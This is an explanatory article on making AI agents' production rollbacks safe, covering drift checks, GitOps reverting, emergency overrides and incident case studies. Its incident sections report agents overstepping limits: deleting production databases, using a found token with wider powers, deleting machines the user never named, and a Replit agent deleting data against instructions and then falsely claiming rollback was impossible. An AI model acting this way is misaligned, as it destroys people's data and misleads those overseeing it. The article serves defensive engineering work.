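Several groups have proposed database-style transactions for agents. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a series of tool calls becomes final only if it meets all its conditions. Otherwise, the system undoes the steps or compensates for them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction, keeping local changes reversible and holding back effects on outside systems. *Atomix* (2026) focuses on when a tool call's effect may become permanent. It notes that restoring an agent's memory to an earlier point doesn't undo an e-mail, a booking or a change to a remote system.

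The checkout rollback would be less likely to end up half-finished if the tool held back both writes until it had confirmed both conditions. A change could still happen between the last confirmation and the writes, unless the systems support conditions or locks. Atomix also works only for calls that go through its adapters, which an engineer installing a hotfix from a laptop wouldn't use.

The tool can undo a mistaken rollback if it saved image C's digest beforehand and the image still exists. It should make that change conditional too, since someone may have installed another fix by then. Reinstalling image C stops the double charging, but the shop still has to find and refund the customers who paid twice in the meantime.

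## What to do when the check finds a mismatch

At 14:02 the rollback tool blocks the checkout agent from restoring version 42. This protects the engineer's work, but 3% of requests are still failing, and someone has to decide what to do next.

That choice depends mostly on why production differs from the record, which the comparison can't show. Barking Iguana's *How to Reconcile CloudFormation Stack Drift Without Losing Fixes*, an exercise for an AWS exam, describes a hypothetical team that inherits forty stacks with 80 drifted resources. Some of the drift comes from old incident fixes and some from mistakes made in the web console. It recommends copying the fixes into the templates and reverting the mistakes, but only after asking whoever made the change, which might take 30 seconds. The same question comes up during an incident, when there is less time to answer it.

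### Five possible responses

| Response | When it is right | In the checkout example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and ask | Nobody handling the incident knows why production differs | Contact the engineer who made the change at 11:00 |
| Write the change into the record first | The change is wanted, and there is time to release it properly | Release the fix and the limit of 200 as version 44 |
| Roll back only the properties that agree | The drifted properties also work with the older version | Not possible, because both properties have drifted |
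| Carry the hotfix over to the older version | The newer version is faulty and the hotfix is still needed | Build version 42 with the fix added |
| Proceed and overwrite | The drift is worthless, or the outage costs more than losing it | Accept double charging until someone can fix it again |

An agent should always stop and ask the engineer first. The question should be short enough to answer from a phone, such as "Is image C still needed, and could it be causing these errors?" If the engineer doesn't reply within a few minutes, the agent should ask the service's owner. Meanwhile it can keep investigating, but it should be careful even with mild remedies. For example, restarting the containers would keep image C but erase any repair someone had made by editing files inside a running container.

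If the engineer replies that image C stops the double charging, the best response depends on what is causing the errors. If the cause is the bank that processes the cards, no rollback will help. If the cause is something new in version 43, and the engineer built image C from version 43's code, image C has the same fault. In that case, the shop needs version 42's code with the fix added and the limit left at 200. Programmers can often copy a single change to an older version with one command, but the fix may rely on code that version 42 lacks. Nobody has run this combination, so it should go through the pipeline's quick tests and then to a small share of customers.

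If the fix itself is causing the errors, the shop has to choose between failed payments and double charges, and a person should make that business decision. Overwriting may well be right, particularly if the failure rate is climbing. Before overwriting, the tool should save image C's digest and the current limit so that someone can restore them.

Writing the change into the record first is the tidiest response, but a later rollback could still bring back the double charging. Once the pipeline has released the fix as version 44, the recorded and live states match, so the check will classify a rollback to version 42 as an intended change and allow it. The record therefore also has to mark versions 42 and 43 as unsafe to return to. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Rebound that supports this by letting administrators make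 particular versions ineligible for rollback while leaving others available. Rebound was built to stop attackers from reinstating old, vulnerable software.

If the engineer had only raised the limit at 11:00 and left image B running, the tool could do a partial rollback by installing image A and keeping the limit at 200. Flux can do this for Kubernetes if the limit is on its ignore list. Nobody has tested this combination either. A higher request limit probably works with either image, but a setting that only version 43 understands could stop version 42 from starting.

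### When the tool cannot read a value

A comparison can also be inconclusive because the tool couldn't read the live value. The gate blocks the item, as it would for a mismatch, but the on-call engineer has to handle it differently because there is no known change to ask anyone about.

Many failed reads are temporary, so the tool should retry for a few seconds and then try another route, such as querying the servers directly. If that fails too, the decision depends on what the action would do to the item. An unread value is in one way more dangerous than a mismatch, because the tool can't save it before acting. When the tool finds image C, it can save the digest and use it to reinstall the image after a mistaken rollback.

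An unread item should therefore always block a deletion or any change that overwrites the only copy of data or settings. For an ordinary rollback, a person may reasonably go ahead if the audit log lists no manual changes since the last deployment, though the log is weaker evidence than a reading of production. The agent shouldn't make that judgment itself. Microsoft's agent did so when its logging service failed, and shut down a virtual machine based on a case it remembered.

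The check can never read some values, such as passwords and the resource types that CloudFormation's preview doesn't support. If the gate blocks whenever it meets one, it will block every rollback of the service, and engineers will get used to overriding it. The team should find another way to compare these values, such as comparing password hashes, or exclude them from the rollback. If neither is possible, the approver should get a list of the unchecked items.

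### Making production follow the record

Engineers disagree about which state should win by default. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*, argue for the record. Their pipeline installs new software on a robot arm. It puts each new version into use for a short trial before recording it as released, so a crash during the trial can leave a version running that the record doesn't list as released. They handle this as follows:

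1. Before changing anything, the pipeline prepares a rollback routine that holds the old version, and sets a deadline for the trial.
2. It puts the new version into use.
3. If the trial succeeds, it records the version as promoted.
4. If anything fails, it runs the rollback routine before it records a result.
5. It then records "rolled back" if the routine worked, or "failed" if the routine itself crashed.

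The pipeline writes the final entry last, so the entry describes what happened to production, not what the pipeline was about to attempt. "Failed" means that production and the pipeline's records may not match and that a person has to resolve the mismatch.

Qin and colleagues compared audit-first rollback with a "fail-open" copy of the same pipeline, which records the failure but leaves the new version running. They forced each pipeline to crash 50 times at each of 12 points. The record matched production in all 600 trials with audit-first rollback and in 200 of 600 with the fail-open copy.

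The gap is less informative than it looks. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-open copy's failures follow from its design, because it leaves out the step that would restore agreement. Its 200 successes also result from how the trials were scored. The copy ended every trial with the new version running and "failed" in the record. This counted as coherent only in the 200 trials where the rollback routine crashed, because audit-first rollback ends those trials the same way. So audit-first rollback restored the old version in 400 trials, and in the other 200 it left the new one running and recorded the failure correctly.

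In the trials, the code never recorded a rollback that hadn't happened, and 95% of runs finished within 335 milliseconds. All the trials ran inside a single process, and the method doesn't cover the operating system killing that process halfway through a rollback.

Suppose the shop applied the same rule to every mismatch. The last consistent entry in its record is version 43, so the tool would install image B and lower the limit to 50. The record and production would then agree, but customers would be paying twice again. Coherence measures only whether the two agree, and Qin and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether the running version behaves well.

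The rule is meant for mismatches caused by a pipeline crash, when the live version has not yet been approved. It makes sense there, especially for a robot that might otherwise move its arm wrongly while an operator thinks. A hotfix, however, is a deliberate change. The rule would be safer for hotfixes if the rollback routine saved the live state instead of the recorded version, as CloudFormation does when a drift-aware update fails.

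### Automatic reverting in GitOps

Many companies already resolve mismatches in favor of the record through a practice called GitOps, in which a program keeps a Kubernetes cluster matched to a Git repository. Two such programs, Flux and Argo CD, have different defaults.

Flux always reverts manual changes to fields that are set in Git. In an example from Flux's *Frequently asked questions*, it reapplies the latest commit every 15 minutes. It can preserve a manual addition, such as an extra label, if the engineer makes it under a special name, but the checkout service's image and request limit would both be set in Git. On that 15-minute schedule, Flux would replace image C by 11:15, and the engineer might not notice that the double charging had resumed.

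Argo CD leaves manual changes alone by default, according to its *Automated Sync Policy*. If the optional self-heal setting is on, it undoes them, by default after five seconds. Even with self-heal off, a hotfix can disappear when something else triggers a deployment. The documentation warns that in applications assembled from several sources, a change to one source can overwrite a manual change to a part that comes from another. It suggests turning automated deployment off altogether for those applications.

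Argo CD can't roll back an application while automated deployment is on. An agent would have to revert the commit in Git instead, and Argo CD would then deploy the older configuration, by default within three minutes. The agent has to run the consistency check before committing the revert, because the deployment follows without further approval. This leaves up to three minutes between the check and the deployment. At an average of six changes an hour, the chance of a change in that time is 26%.

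Automatic reverting can also interfere with an emergency repair. GitLab runs a platform on Flux, and GitLab's *Incident Response* warns that Flux "can undo ad-hoc fixes" during an incident. Responders suspend Flux for the affected service, patch the cluster by hand and then resume Flux. Other controllers, such as one that adjusts each container's memory, stay active while Flux is suspended. If the responders resume Flux before adding the patch to Git, Flux will remove the patch.

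Still, if automatic reverting ensures that drift never lasts longer than 15 minutes, the deployment history is nearly always right, and an agent can base decisions on it much more safely. But every lasting repair then has to go through Git, and whether that is practical depends largely on how quickly a company's pipeline can release an urgent fix. Engineers have little reason to change production by hand if a release takes three minutes, but if it takes forty, they will suspend the tool in every serious incident, and the record may again be wrong. While reverting is suspended for a service, the agent should therefore treat that service as probably having unrecorded changes.

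### Writing live changes back into the code

NSync, a system built by Yang and colleagues, resolves a mismatch by editing the Terraform files to match production. It infers what someone changed by hand from the cloud's activity logs.

In NSync, a language model condenses the logs into a short list of lasting changes, then drafts an edit to the files. A read-only tool reports which resources still differ from the cloud, and the model revises the edit until none do. A second tool makes the model review all its edits so far, because it can start changing things it wasn't asked to. NSync never tries an edit on live infrastructure. It keeps notes on what worked for each project.

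Yang and colleagues tested NSync on 372 drift scenarios in five Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources. Most of the scenarios came from AWS's operating procedures. The team judged the edits for each scenario against a correct version of the files. NSync produced a correct edit within three attempts in 97% of scenarios, compared with 71% for a general-purpose agent using the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the first attempt, the figures were 80% and 49%.

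Terraform's plans sometimes misled the general-purpose agent into concluding that applying the old files was the right repair, which in production would have erased the change it was supposed to record. On one project, removing NSync's report of remaining differences cut its success from 98% to 60%.

In an emergency, the first-attempt figure matters more than the 97%. The 97% counts a scenario as solved if any of three edits was correct, and the researchers could tell which one was because they had the answer. An engineer at 14:02 doesn't have the answer, and one first edit in five would be wrong. On one of the five projects, about one in three first edits was wrong. Newer models may do better, but an agent shouldn't roll back on the assumption that NSync has just corrected the record.

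The engineer can catch many wrong edits by running the three-way comparison again. For example, if the edited files list a limit of 100 and production has 200, the item still fails. The comparison is less reliable for resources created by hand, because Terraform's preview can't fully check edits for resources it doesn't manage yet. It is therefore better to run NSync in the hour after a hotfix than in the minute before a rollback. If it had run at 11:05, a proposed edit could have been ready for review long before the alert.

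NSync also treats every change as worth keeping. Yang and colleagues leave separating wanted from unwanted drift to future work. If a developer forgot to close a firewall port, NSync would write the open port into the files, and every later deployment would keep it open, so a person should approve each edit.

For the checkout service, the edit would also be incomplete. If the Terraform files set the image and the limit, NSync could add image C's digest and the limit of 200, but not the corrected code, which exists only where the engineer wrote it. The next version the pipeline builds from the repository would contain the double-charging bug again unless the engineer also commits the code.

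### What the check costs and saves

Checking delays a rollback slightly, but blocking it because of a mismatch delays it much longer. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on figures that each company has to estimate. The figures below are invented.

Suppose 5% of rollbacks would erase a hotfix, costing $200,000 each time. The check takes half a minute, catches 90% of these, and wrongly blocks 4% of other rollbacks. Each block adds ten minutes of review, and the outage costs $2,000 a minute.

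| | Calculation | Average per rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from hotfixes kept | 5% × 90% × $200,000 | $9,000 |
| Cost of running the check | 0.5 minutes × $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of reviewing correct blocks | 5% × 90% × 10 minutes × $2,000 | $900 |
| Cost of reviewing wrong blocks | 95% × 4% × 10 minutes × $2,000 | $760 |

The check saves $9,000 and costs $2,660, a gain of $6,340 per rollback. To find the break-even point, let p be the share of rollbacks that would erase a hotfix:

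180,000p = 1,000 + 18,000p + 800(1 − p)

The left side is the saving, and the right side has the costs of running the check, of correct blocks and of wrong blocks. The solution is p ≈ 0.011, so the check breaks even if about 1.1% of rollbacks encounter such drift.

The gain disappears if a review takes 48 minutes per block, which could easily happen at night if only one person can explain image C. The check would also lose money if a lost hotfix cost less than about $59,000. A team for which losing a hotfix costs little and an outage costs a lot might sensibly run the comparison, show the result to the engineer on call and let the rollback proceed.

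Two of the assumptions probably skew the estimated saving in opposite directions. The calculation counts a cost of $2,000 for every minute of delay, as if the rollback would have ended the outage, but waiting costs nothing extra when the bank is at fault. It also assumes that reviewers always make the right decision after a correct block. If they approve a third of the harmful rollbacks, the saving falls to $6,000. They may be more likely to approve them if nearly half the blocks are wrong, as in these figures.

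The same arithmetic helps when the tool can't read a value. Going ahead without the value risks $200,000, and a ten-minute block costs $20,000, so blocking is worthwhile only if the chance of an unrecorded hotfix is above 10%. A chance that high is plausible if engineers have been working on the service all morning, but less so if nobody has touched it in weeks. If the action would delete a database worth $5 million, the threshold drops to 0.4%, so an unread value should always stop a deletion.

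### Who may override a refusal

Any check will sometimes be wrong at a bad moment, so people need a way to override it. Google Cloud has a feature that blocks container images a company hasn't approved, with an emergency override called breakglass. According to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, an engineer adds a particular label to the description of what should run, and the blocked image can then run. Google logs every use, even when the policy would have allowed the image anyway, and a company can set an alert on the log entries. For its Cloud Run service, Google Cloud also asks for a written justification.

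People can add a label quickly in an emergency, but so can an agent that can edit the description. The right to override the consistency check should therefore belong to named people, such as the engineer on call and the service's owner, and never to the agent's account. Overrides for deletions should ideally require a second person. The label also stays in the file until someone removes it, so an override meant for one afternoon can apply to later deployments without anyone noticing.

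AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* describes temporary emergency access. An engineer requests a more powerful role, an approver agrees, and the engineer gets credentials. When these expire, the engineer has to ask again. AWS advises against adding permissions to someone's existing account, because it becomes unclear what access the person had during the incident, and people may forget to remove the added permissions. Since the login system can fail, AWS also recommends a few dedicated emergency accounts, each belonging to one person, with alerts to a wide group whenever someone uses one.

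An override of the consistency check should apply to one rollback and only to the recorded, live and target values that the person saw when approving it. If the live image changes two minutes later, the approval no longer applies, and a conditional write can enforce this. An unused override should expire within minutes. Standing exceptions, such as ignoring the request limit on the checkout service, need an owner and an end date because they can block later changes. For example, while another program manages an ignored field, Flux won't update it even if someone changes the value in Git.

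The override should also be recorded. Rebound, by Burke and colleagues, treats a rollback as a declared action that a policy has to authorize. It logs who ordered the rollback, why, and exactly what changed, and nobody can alter the log unnoticed. In tests with GitLab pipelines, this added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to the duration of complex ones, a delay that would hardly matter in an incident. But a company would have to adapt its deployment software to call Rebound, and a simpler log that the agent can't write to would provide much of the benefit.

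### Recording a hotfix when it is made

When the agent finds a mismatch at 14:00, most of the trouble comes from an emergency change that nobody recorded at 11:00. Companies often require engineers to document these changes. The Secure Controls Framework's *Documenting Emergency Changes* (2026), part of a catalog of security rules, calls for the results of each change and an explanation of why the normal procedure wasn't possible. An engineer could meet that requirement with a report written the next day, which would be too late for the agent.

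It is better to have one command that makes the change and records it. The engineer types the new values and a reason. The command reads the old values itself, changes production and adds an entry like this to the deployment history:

```json
{
  "service": "checkout",
  "made_at": "11:00",
  "made_by": "engineer's own account",
  "changes": [
    {"name": "image", "from": "B", "to": "C"},
    {"name": "request_limit", "from": 50, "to": 200}
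  ],
  "reason": "Stops double charging",
  "code_committed": false,
  "unsafe_targets": [42, 43],
  "review_by": "tomorrow 11:00"
}
```

If the history is unavailable, the command should still change production and save the entry to add when the history is back. Otherwise, engineers will avoid the command during the incidents where they need it. Some will avoid it anyway, so a regular scan of the audit logs can find their changes, create an entry for each with the reason left blank, and notify them to fill it in while they still remember.

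The review date keeps the hotfix from becoming permanent by neglect. By then, someone should have committed the code and released it through the pipeline, or removed the change. The entry shouldn't expire automatically, because image C would still be running and the agent would again rely on a history that omits it.

With this entry in place, the agent would have found at 14:00 that the newest change to the service was three hours old and concerned payments. It could have asked the engineer about image C before proposing anything. If it had requested version 42 anyway, the comparison would not have stopped the rollback, since the record and production now agree. The tool would still have blocked it because version 42 is on the list of unsafe targets.

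## What these checks cannot catch

A passing check shows that nobody has changed the listed items outside the pipeline, but those items may have been wrong from the start, and changing them may not be safe. At 10:59, just before the engineer's repair, the checkout service was running image B with a request limit of 50, exactly as the pipeline had recorded, but some customers were paying twice.

### Data the older version cannot read

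Suppose nobody touched the checkout service at 11:00, but version 43 changed how it saves payments. Version 42 wrote the price in dollars to a database column called `amount`. Version 43 writes it in cents to a new column, `amount_cents`, and leaves `amount` empty.

At 14:00 the agent asks to roll back to version 42. The image and the limit match the record. The database check passes too, because version 42 needs the `amount` column, which still exists. But that column is empty for every payment since the release, so version 42 can't display or refund those payments.

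A change in how programs write data for each other is the most common reason for being unable to roll back, according to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*. Amazon splits such a change into two releases. After the Prepare release, every server can read both formats but still writes the old one. After the Activate release, the servers write the new one. For the checkout service, that would look like this:

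| Release | Reads | Writes | Safe to return to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 42 | `amount` | `amount` | |
| Version 43 (Prepare) | Both columns | `amount` | Version 42 |
| Version 44 (Activate) | Both columns | `amount_cents` | Version 43, but not 42 |

Undoing either release alone is safe, but undoing both is unsafe once version 44 has saved a payment. Amazon therefore waits between the two releases, usually for a few days, to make sure it won't need to return to the version before Prepare. An agent could undo both in minutes if it rolled back once, found that the errors continued and rolled back again. To prevent this, the pipeline can record the oldest version that can read the current data, and the rollback tool can refuse to go back any further.

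The Prepare release also has to reach every server. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, even if others missed the release, and those servers would fail on the new data. When Amazon changed how DynamoDB's servers communicate, the engineer coordinating the work confirmed each phase on every server. A consistency check that reads the version from each server can also confirm this.

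The old column should stay until a program has copied all the old payments into the new one, a step AWS calls backfilling. Deleting it then rules out rolling back to version 43 as well, because that version still writes to it. Feature flags don't help here. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) points out that switching a new feature off is no use if the old code reads a column that no longer exists.

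The three-way comparison also doesn't cover the minutes when both versions run side by side, because a rollback usually replaces servers in groups and the target state describes only the end result. AWS gives the example of two servers that send each other a signal every five seconds and close the connection if one doesn't arrive in time. If a new version sends the signal every ten seconds, servers still on the old version drop their connections to the new ones, both during the release and during a rollback. To avoid this, the Prepare release would make every server wait ten seconds for a signal, and the Activate release would then slow the signal.

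A fault of this kind hit Azure Front Door, which routes web traffic for Microsoft's customers, on 29 October 2025. According to paddo, valid customer settings passed through two versions of the control system and triggered a dormant bug, and the outage lasted eight and a half hours. Microsoft released changes in stages and kept a saved good configuration, but it had no test with both versions running.

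Amazon tests for such faults by installing a change on about half of a test system's servers, then on the rest, and rolling it back in the same steps under simulated traffic. Some of its earlier tests missed faults because each service had only one server or the new version went onto every server at once. DynamoDB's engineers also roll back on purpose before each deployment. They explain that the state after a rollback can differ from the state before the release (quoted in Willison, 2022).

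### Payments, messages and other outside effects

A rollback changes only the shop's own systems, so it can't take back a card payment, an e-mail or an order already sent to a warehouse.

The risk grows when a recovery restores data as well as code. Suppose the shop restores its database from a 13:00 copy. The card company still has the payments from the next hour, but the restored database lists those orders as unpaid, so the service may charge for them again. The checks would miss this because the image, the limit and the database structure would all match the record.

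Agents can make the same mistake when they recover from a crash by returning to a saved point. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) got an agent built with the LangGraph framework to make the same payment twice this way. This can happen even when the saved point is accurate, because returning to it doesn't undo the first payment.

One protection is a journal, where the system logs each operation before carrying it out. Vanlightly's *Remediation* lists it among the methods agent builders can borrow from databases. To keep a record of effects outside the system, such as payments, the journal has to be stored somewhere the rollback doesn't restore. Otherwise, the rollback will also erase the journal's entries for the period it undoes. Giving each payment its own number also helps prevent duplicate charges, if the card company refuses numbers it has already processed.

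A correcting transaction, such as a refund, is the only remedy for effects that have already happened, and paddo advises teams to write the code for these transactions before they need it. Before a person approves a rollback that restores data, the tool can also show how many payments and messages the service has sent since the restore point. If the number is large, repairing the current version may take less work than rolling back.

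### Things that no record lists

Suppose someone in the shop's finance department set up, by hand, a program that reads a copy of the payments database every night. The infrastructure files list the copy but not the program. A clean-up agent finds that no recorded service uses the copy and that all its live properties match the record, so it deletes the copy, and the finance reports stop.

The check missed the program because neither the planned action nor the records, from which the check builds its list, mentioned it. An inventory of the account might have found the program, but not its connection to the database. To find that, the tool would have to look at what has connected to the database recently. It would have to look back at least a day to find a nightly program, which won't appear in the last hour's connections. Another method is to disconnect the copy for a month and wait for complaints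 before deleting it.

The checks can also miss a changed password, because teams deliberately keep passwords out of most records. If the shop has replaced its database password since version 42 last ran, version 42 may be unable to connect even if the rollback installs the right image and the right limit. Rolling back one server first would reveal this within seconds, with little effect on customers.

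### When the record and production are both wrong

On 13 July 2026, a coding agent emptied the production database of Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian software engineer. Lemos had asked GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to generate sample data for local testing. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, the agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up that emptied the users table and every table that depended on it. The project's setting for the test database contained the address of the live one. In a screenshot described in eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the agent reported that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests".

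The address in the settings was itself wrong, and the tests used it, so comparing the recorded address with the one in use would have found no difference. Comparing the tables would probably have passed too, since a test database normally has the same structure as production.

Only evidence from outside the setting could have revealed the mistake. For instance, a team can store a "production" label in the production database and have the clean-up stop if it finds that label. Better still, the account that runs the tests should have no access to production, so a wrong address produces a login error.

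Version 8 of Prisma, software that manages database structures, offers a partial remedy. Each database stores a marker of its current structure, and a planned change can run only if the marker matches the change's starting point. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) presents this as protection against a wrong address. It works if the test and production databases have different structures, but just after a release they are often at the same version, so the markers match and the change goes ahead. The marker also wouldn't have helped Lemos, because the clean-up removed data without changing the structure.

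### The right action on the wrong object

An agent can also choose a suitable action and apply it to the wrong target, as happened in the second step of the DataTalks.Club incident. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use in which a user authorized deleting virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working folders. This may have destroyed unsaved work on machine 6.

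A simple slip can have the same effect. GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files after trying to point the variable that holds the home folder's address to a temporary folder, according to a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux quoted in Willison (2026). The model then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

In both cases, the machines and folders would have matched any record of them. Relying on the model to be careful isn't enough either. OpenAI tested whether its models could finish coding tasks without overwriting changes a user had made in the meantime. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 out of 1 for preserving the changes, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Both scored 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly. OpenAI designed the test to be hard, so these scores aren't error rates for everyday work, and newer models may do better.

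### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

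The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete disks. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, and Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation.

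Afterwards Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation fits the sequence of events, but it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion because a language model composes such explanations after the event.

The volume would have passed a comparison of its recorded and live states. It existed under its recorded ID and was working normally, and neither account mentions a manual change to it. The recorded and live values were equal and the target was "no volume", so the deletion would have counted as an intended change under the five cases. Rereading production a second before the request would have given the same result.

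Two other comparisons would have failed. The task belonged to staging but the volume belonged to production, and the list of things Crane wanted deleted was empty.

The token in this incident covered the whole account. Crane describes every Railway token as all-powerful. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists narrower ones, including a token for a single project, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

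Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on the backups, partly because they describe different moments. Crane wrote his account roughly 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. He wrote that Railway kept the ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too, and that the newest backup he could restore was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster, and the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported.

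In the meantime, people arrived to collect rental cars and the companies had no record of who they were. Crane helped his customers rebuild their bookings from e-mails, calendars and the payment company Stripe. His newest customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them.

Railway had a safeguard that would have prevented most of this. A volume deleted in its web dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but one deleted through the API disappeared immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour recovery period to API deletions.

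### A comparison that erased a database, July 2026

Two weeks after Lemos lost his data, another agent mistook a production database for a disposable one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the case to 28 July 2026. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live Supabase database of a personal website and let it repair the database's structure.

The command that did the damage, `prisma migrate diff`, is meant to list the differences between two database structures. Prisma keeps each change to a structure in a file called a migration. Before version 8, it worked out their combined effect by running them all in a scratch copy called the "shadow database", which it wiped without asking at the start of every run. The agent supplied the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the live database.

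Prisma then rebuilt the live database from an outdated set of migrations. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that this reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't contain them. The agent noticed the damage and told the developer, who recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

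A check that the address was valid would have passed, because the address led to the database that the agent was supposed to repair. Comparing the migrations with production would have revealed the two extra tables, a useful warning that the record was old, but not that the next command would erase everything. A team that runs its check only before destructive actions might not have run it, because `diff` looks like it only reads information.

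The useful test here compares the addresses of the live database and the shadow database and raises an alarm if they match, because the two databases must be different. Prisma's documentation warned users not to give the same address for both, but the tool didn't enforce that. Prisma had added a guard for agents in 2025, but *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes it as a confirmation step for `prisma migrate reset`, which is a different command, and guarding commands by name protects only against the ones somebody thought of.

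Prisma 8 works out the differences from stored descriptions, without connecting to a database, so there is no shadow database to confuse with the live one. Like the older design, a team's consistency check runs comparison commands against production, so the account that runs them should have read-only access. If the agent had used such an account, the database would have rejected the wipe.

### When the rollback misses the cause

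In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo reports asking Railway's built-in agent to analyze a connection error. The agent deleted the database and its disk, then set up new, empty ones. A fresh database may well accept connections, so a test for the original error could have passed afterwards.

A rollback could also miss the cause of a larger outage. On 18 November 2025, the web infrastructure company Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database. As paddo recounts, a query then returned duplicate rows, which made a bot-detection file too large for the software that read it. That software crashed, and the outage lasted nearly six hours. An agent that compared the crashing software with its deployment history would likely have found no drift, and rolling the software back would have left the oversized file in place.

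It is hard to tell how often companies roll back for the wrong reason. Stripe deployed its payment software 5,978 times in one year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments, or 18%. Stripe hasn't published how many were false alarms, according to paddo.

AWS recommends comparing the code and libraries of the current release with those of the older one before choosing a rollback. If the fault affects only one environment, it suggests that waiting for a corrected release may be better. Before rolling back the checkout service, the agent should have to name a difference between versions 43 and 42 that could make payments fail, because without one it would only be guessing that the rollback will help.

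A team can also test the diagnosis on one server. Suppose the shop returns one of its ten checkout servers to version 42 and waits until that server has handled 1,000 requests. If version 43 caused the errors, about two of those requests should fail, the normal 0.2%. If the bank is at fault, about 30 should fail, as on the other servers. On a busy site, that difference is large enough to identify the cause within minutes. The test wouldn't reveal double charging unless someone also compared the number of charges per order.

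### Safeguards for what the check misses

Each failure needs its own safeguard:

| Failure | Main safeguard | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| The older version can't read the data | Two-step releases and a stored oldest safe version | Returning past the Prepare release |
| Outside effects | A journal and ready-made correcting transactions | Messages that people have already read |
| Unlisted dependencies | Deletion protection and delayed deletion | Users who don't notice until the delay is over |
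| Missing or changed passwords | Staged execution | Passwords that the older version needs only occasionally |
| Record and production both wrong | Separate accounts for testing, and a limit on removals | Errors smaller than the limit |
| The wrong object | Comparing the planned set with the intended set | A mistake in the intended set |
| The wrong diagnosis | Staged execution with some servers left unchanged | Faults that nobody measures |
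| Data loss from any of these | Separate, tested backups | Changes since the last backup |

**Deletion protection** is a setting that makes a provider refuse to delete an object until someone turns the setting off. It would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the agent's token couldn't also change the setting. Neither deletion protection nor delayed deletion would have helped in the two July cases, because the contents of the databases were deleted, not the databases themselves.

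**Backups** cover all of these losses to some degree, provided that the credentials that can delete the original can't also delete the backups. They should also be stored in a different place from the original. Restoring one regularly is the only way to learn whether it works and how old its data would be. Restoring a three-month-old copy left PocketOS with the mismatch at Stripe, so a restore plan needs a step for matching the data with outside systems.

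**A limit on removals** stops any request that would delete more than a set amount. It should measure the amount of data, not the number of objects, because PocketOS lost everything in a request that named one volume. Prisma 8 can block a `DELETE` command that doesn't specify which rows to remove. But the clean-up that emptied Lemos's tables used `TRUNCATE` instead, and Prisma's rules don't apply to a program that bypasses its library. Enforcing the limit in the database or at the provider's API is safer.

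**Staged execution** means acting on a small part of the system, waiting, and then continuing. It limits how many customers a fault affects but, as Brooker (2022) points out, doesn't make the fault less likely. The wait helps only if someone is watching for problems. In AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*, a typical step replaces at most 33% of the servers. According to paddo, Amazon takes most of a week to bring a release to every region. A rollback during an outage can't wait that long, so its stages have to be minutes apart and will miss faults that take longer to appear. A single database can't be deleted in stages, which is another reason to delay deletions.

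**Comparing the planned set with the intended set** is the most direct safeguard against acting on the wrong object. Before acting, the tool lists everything the command would remove, including attached items such as backups, and blocks the command if anything is missing from the requester's written list. In OpenAI's case, it would have blocked the deletion of machines 5, 6 and 7 because the list contained only 1, 2 and 3. In PocketOS's case, the list was empty, so it would have blocked any deletion.

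The agent must not write the list itself, or it will copy its own mistake. The tool also needs a full account of what a command does. Prisma 8's update command provides one for structural changes. When it runs without a person present, it refuses and lists each operation that would destroy data, and approval covers only the operations in the current plan. The July `diff` command offered no such list, so only read-only access would have stopped it.

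If data disappears, the agent that deleted it shouldn't be in charge of recovery. Vanlightly describes a 2025 case in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back.

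## How to test the check and judge its results

The shop can test its check before a real incident by staging one in a copy of production, using harmless manual changes.

### A drill

For the checkout service, a drill could go like this:

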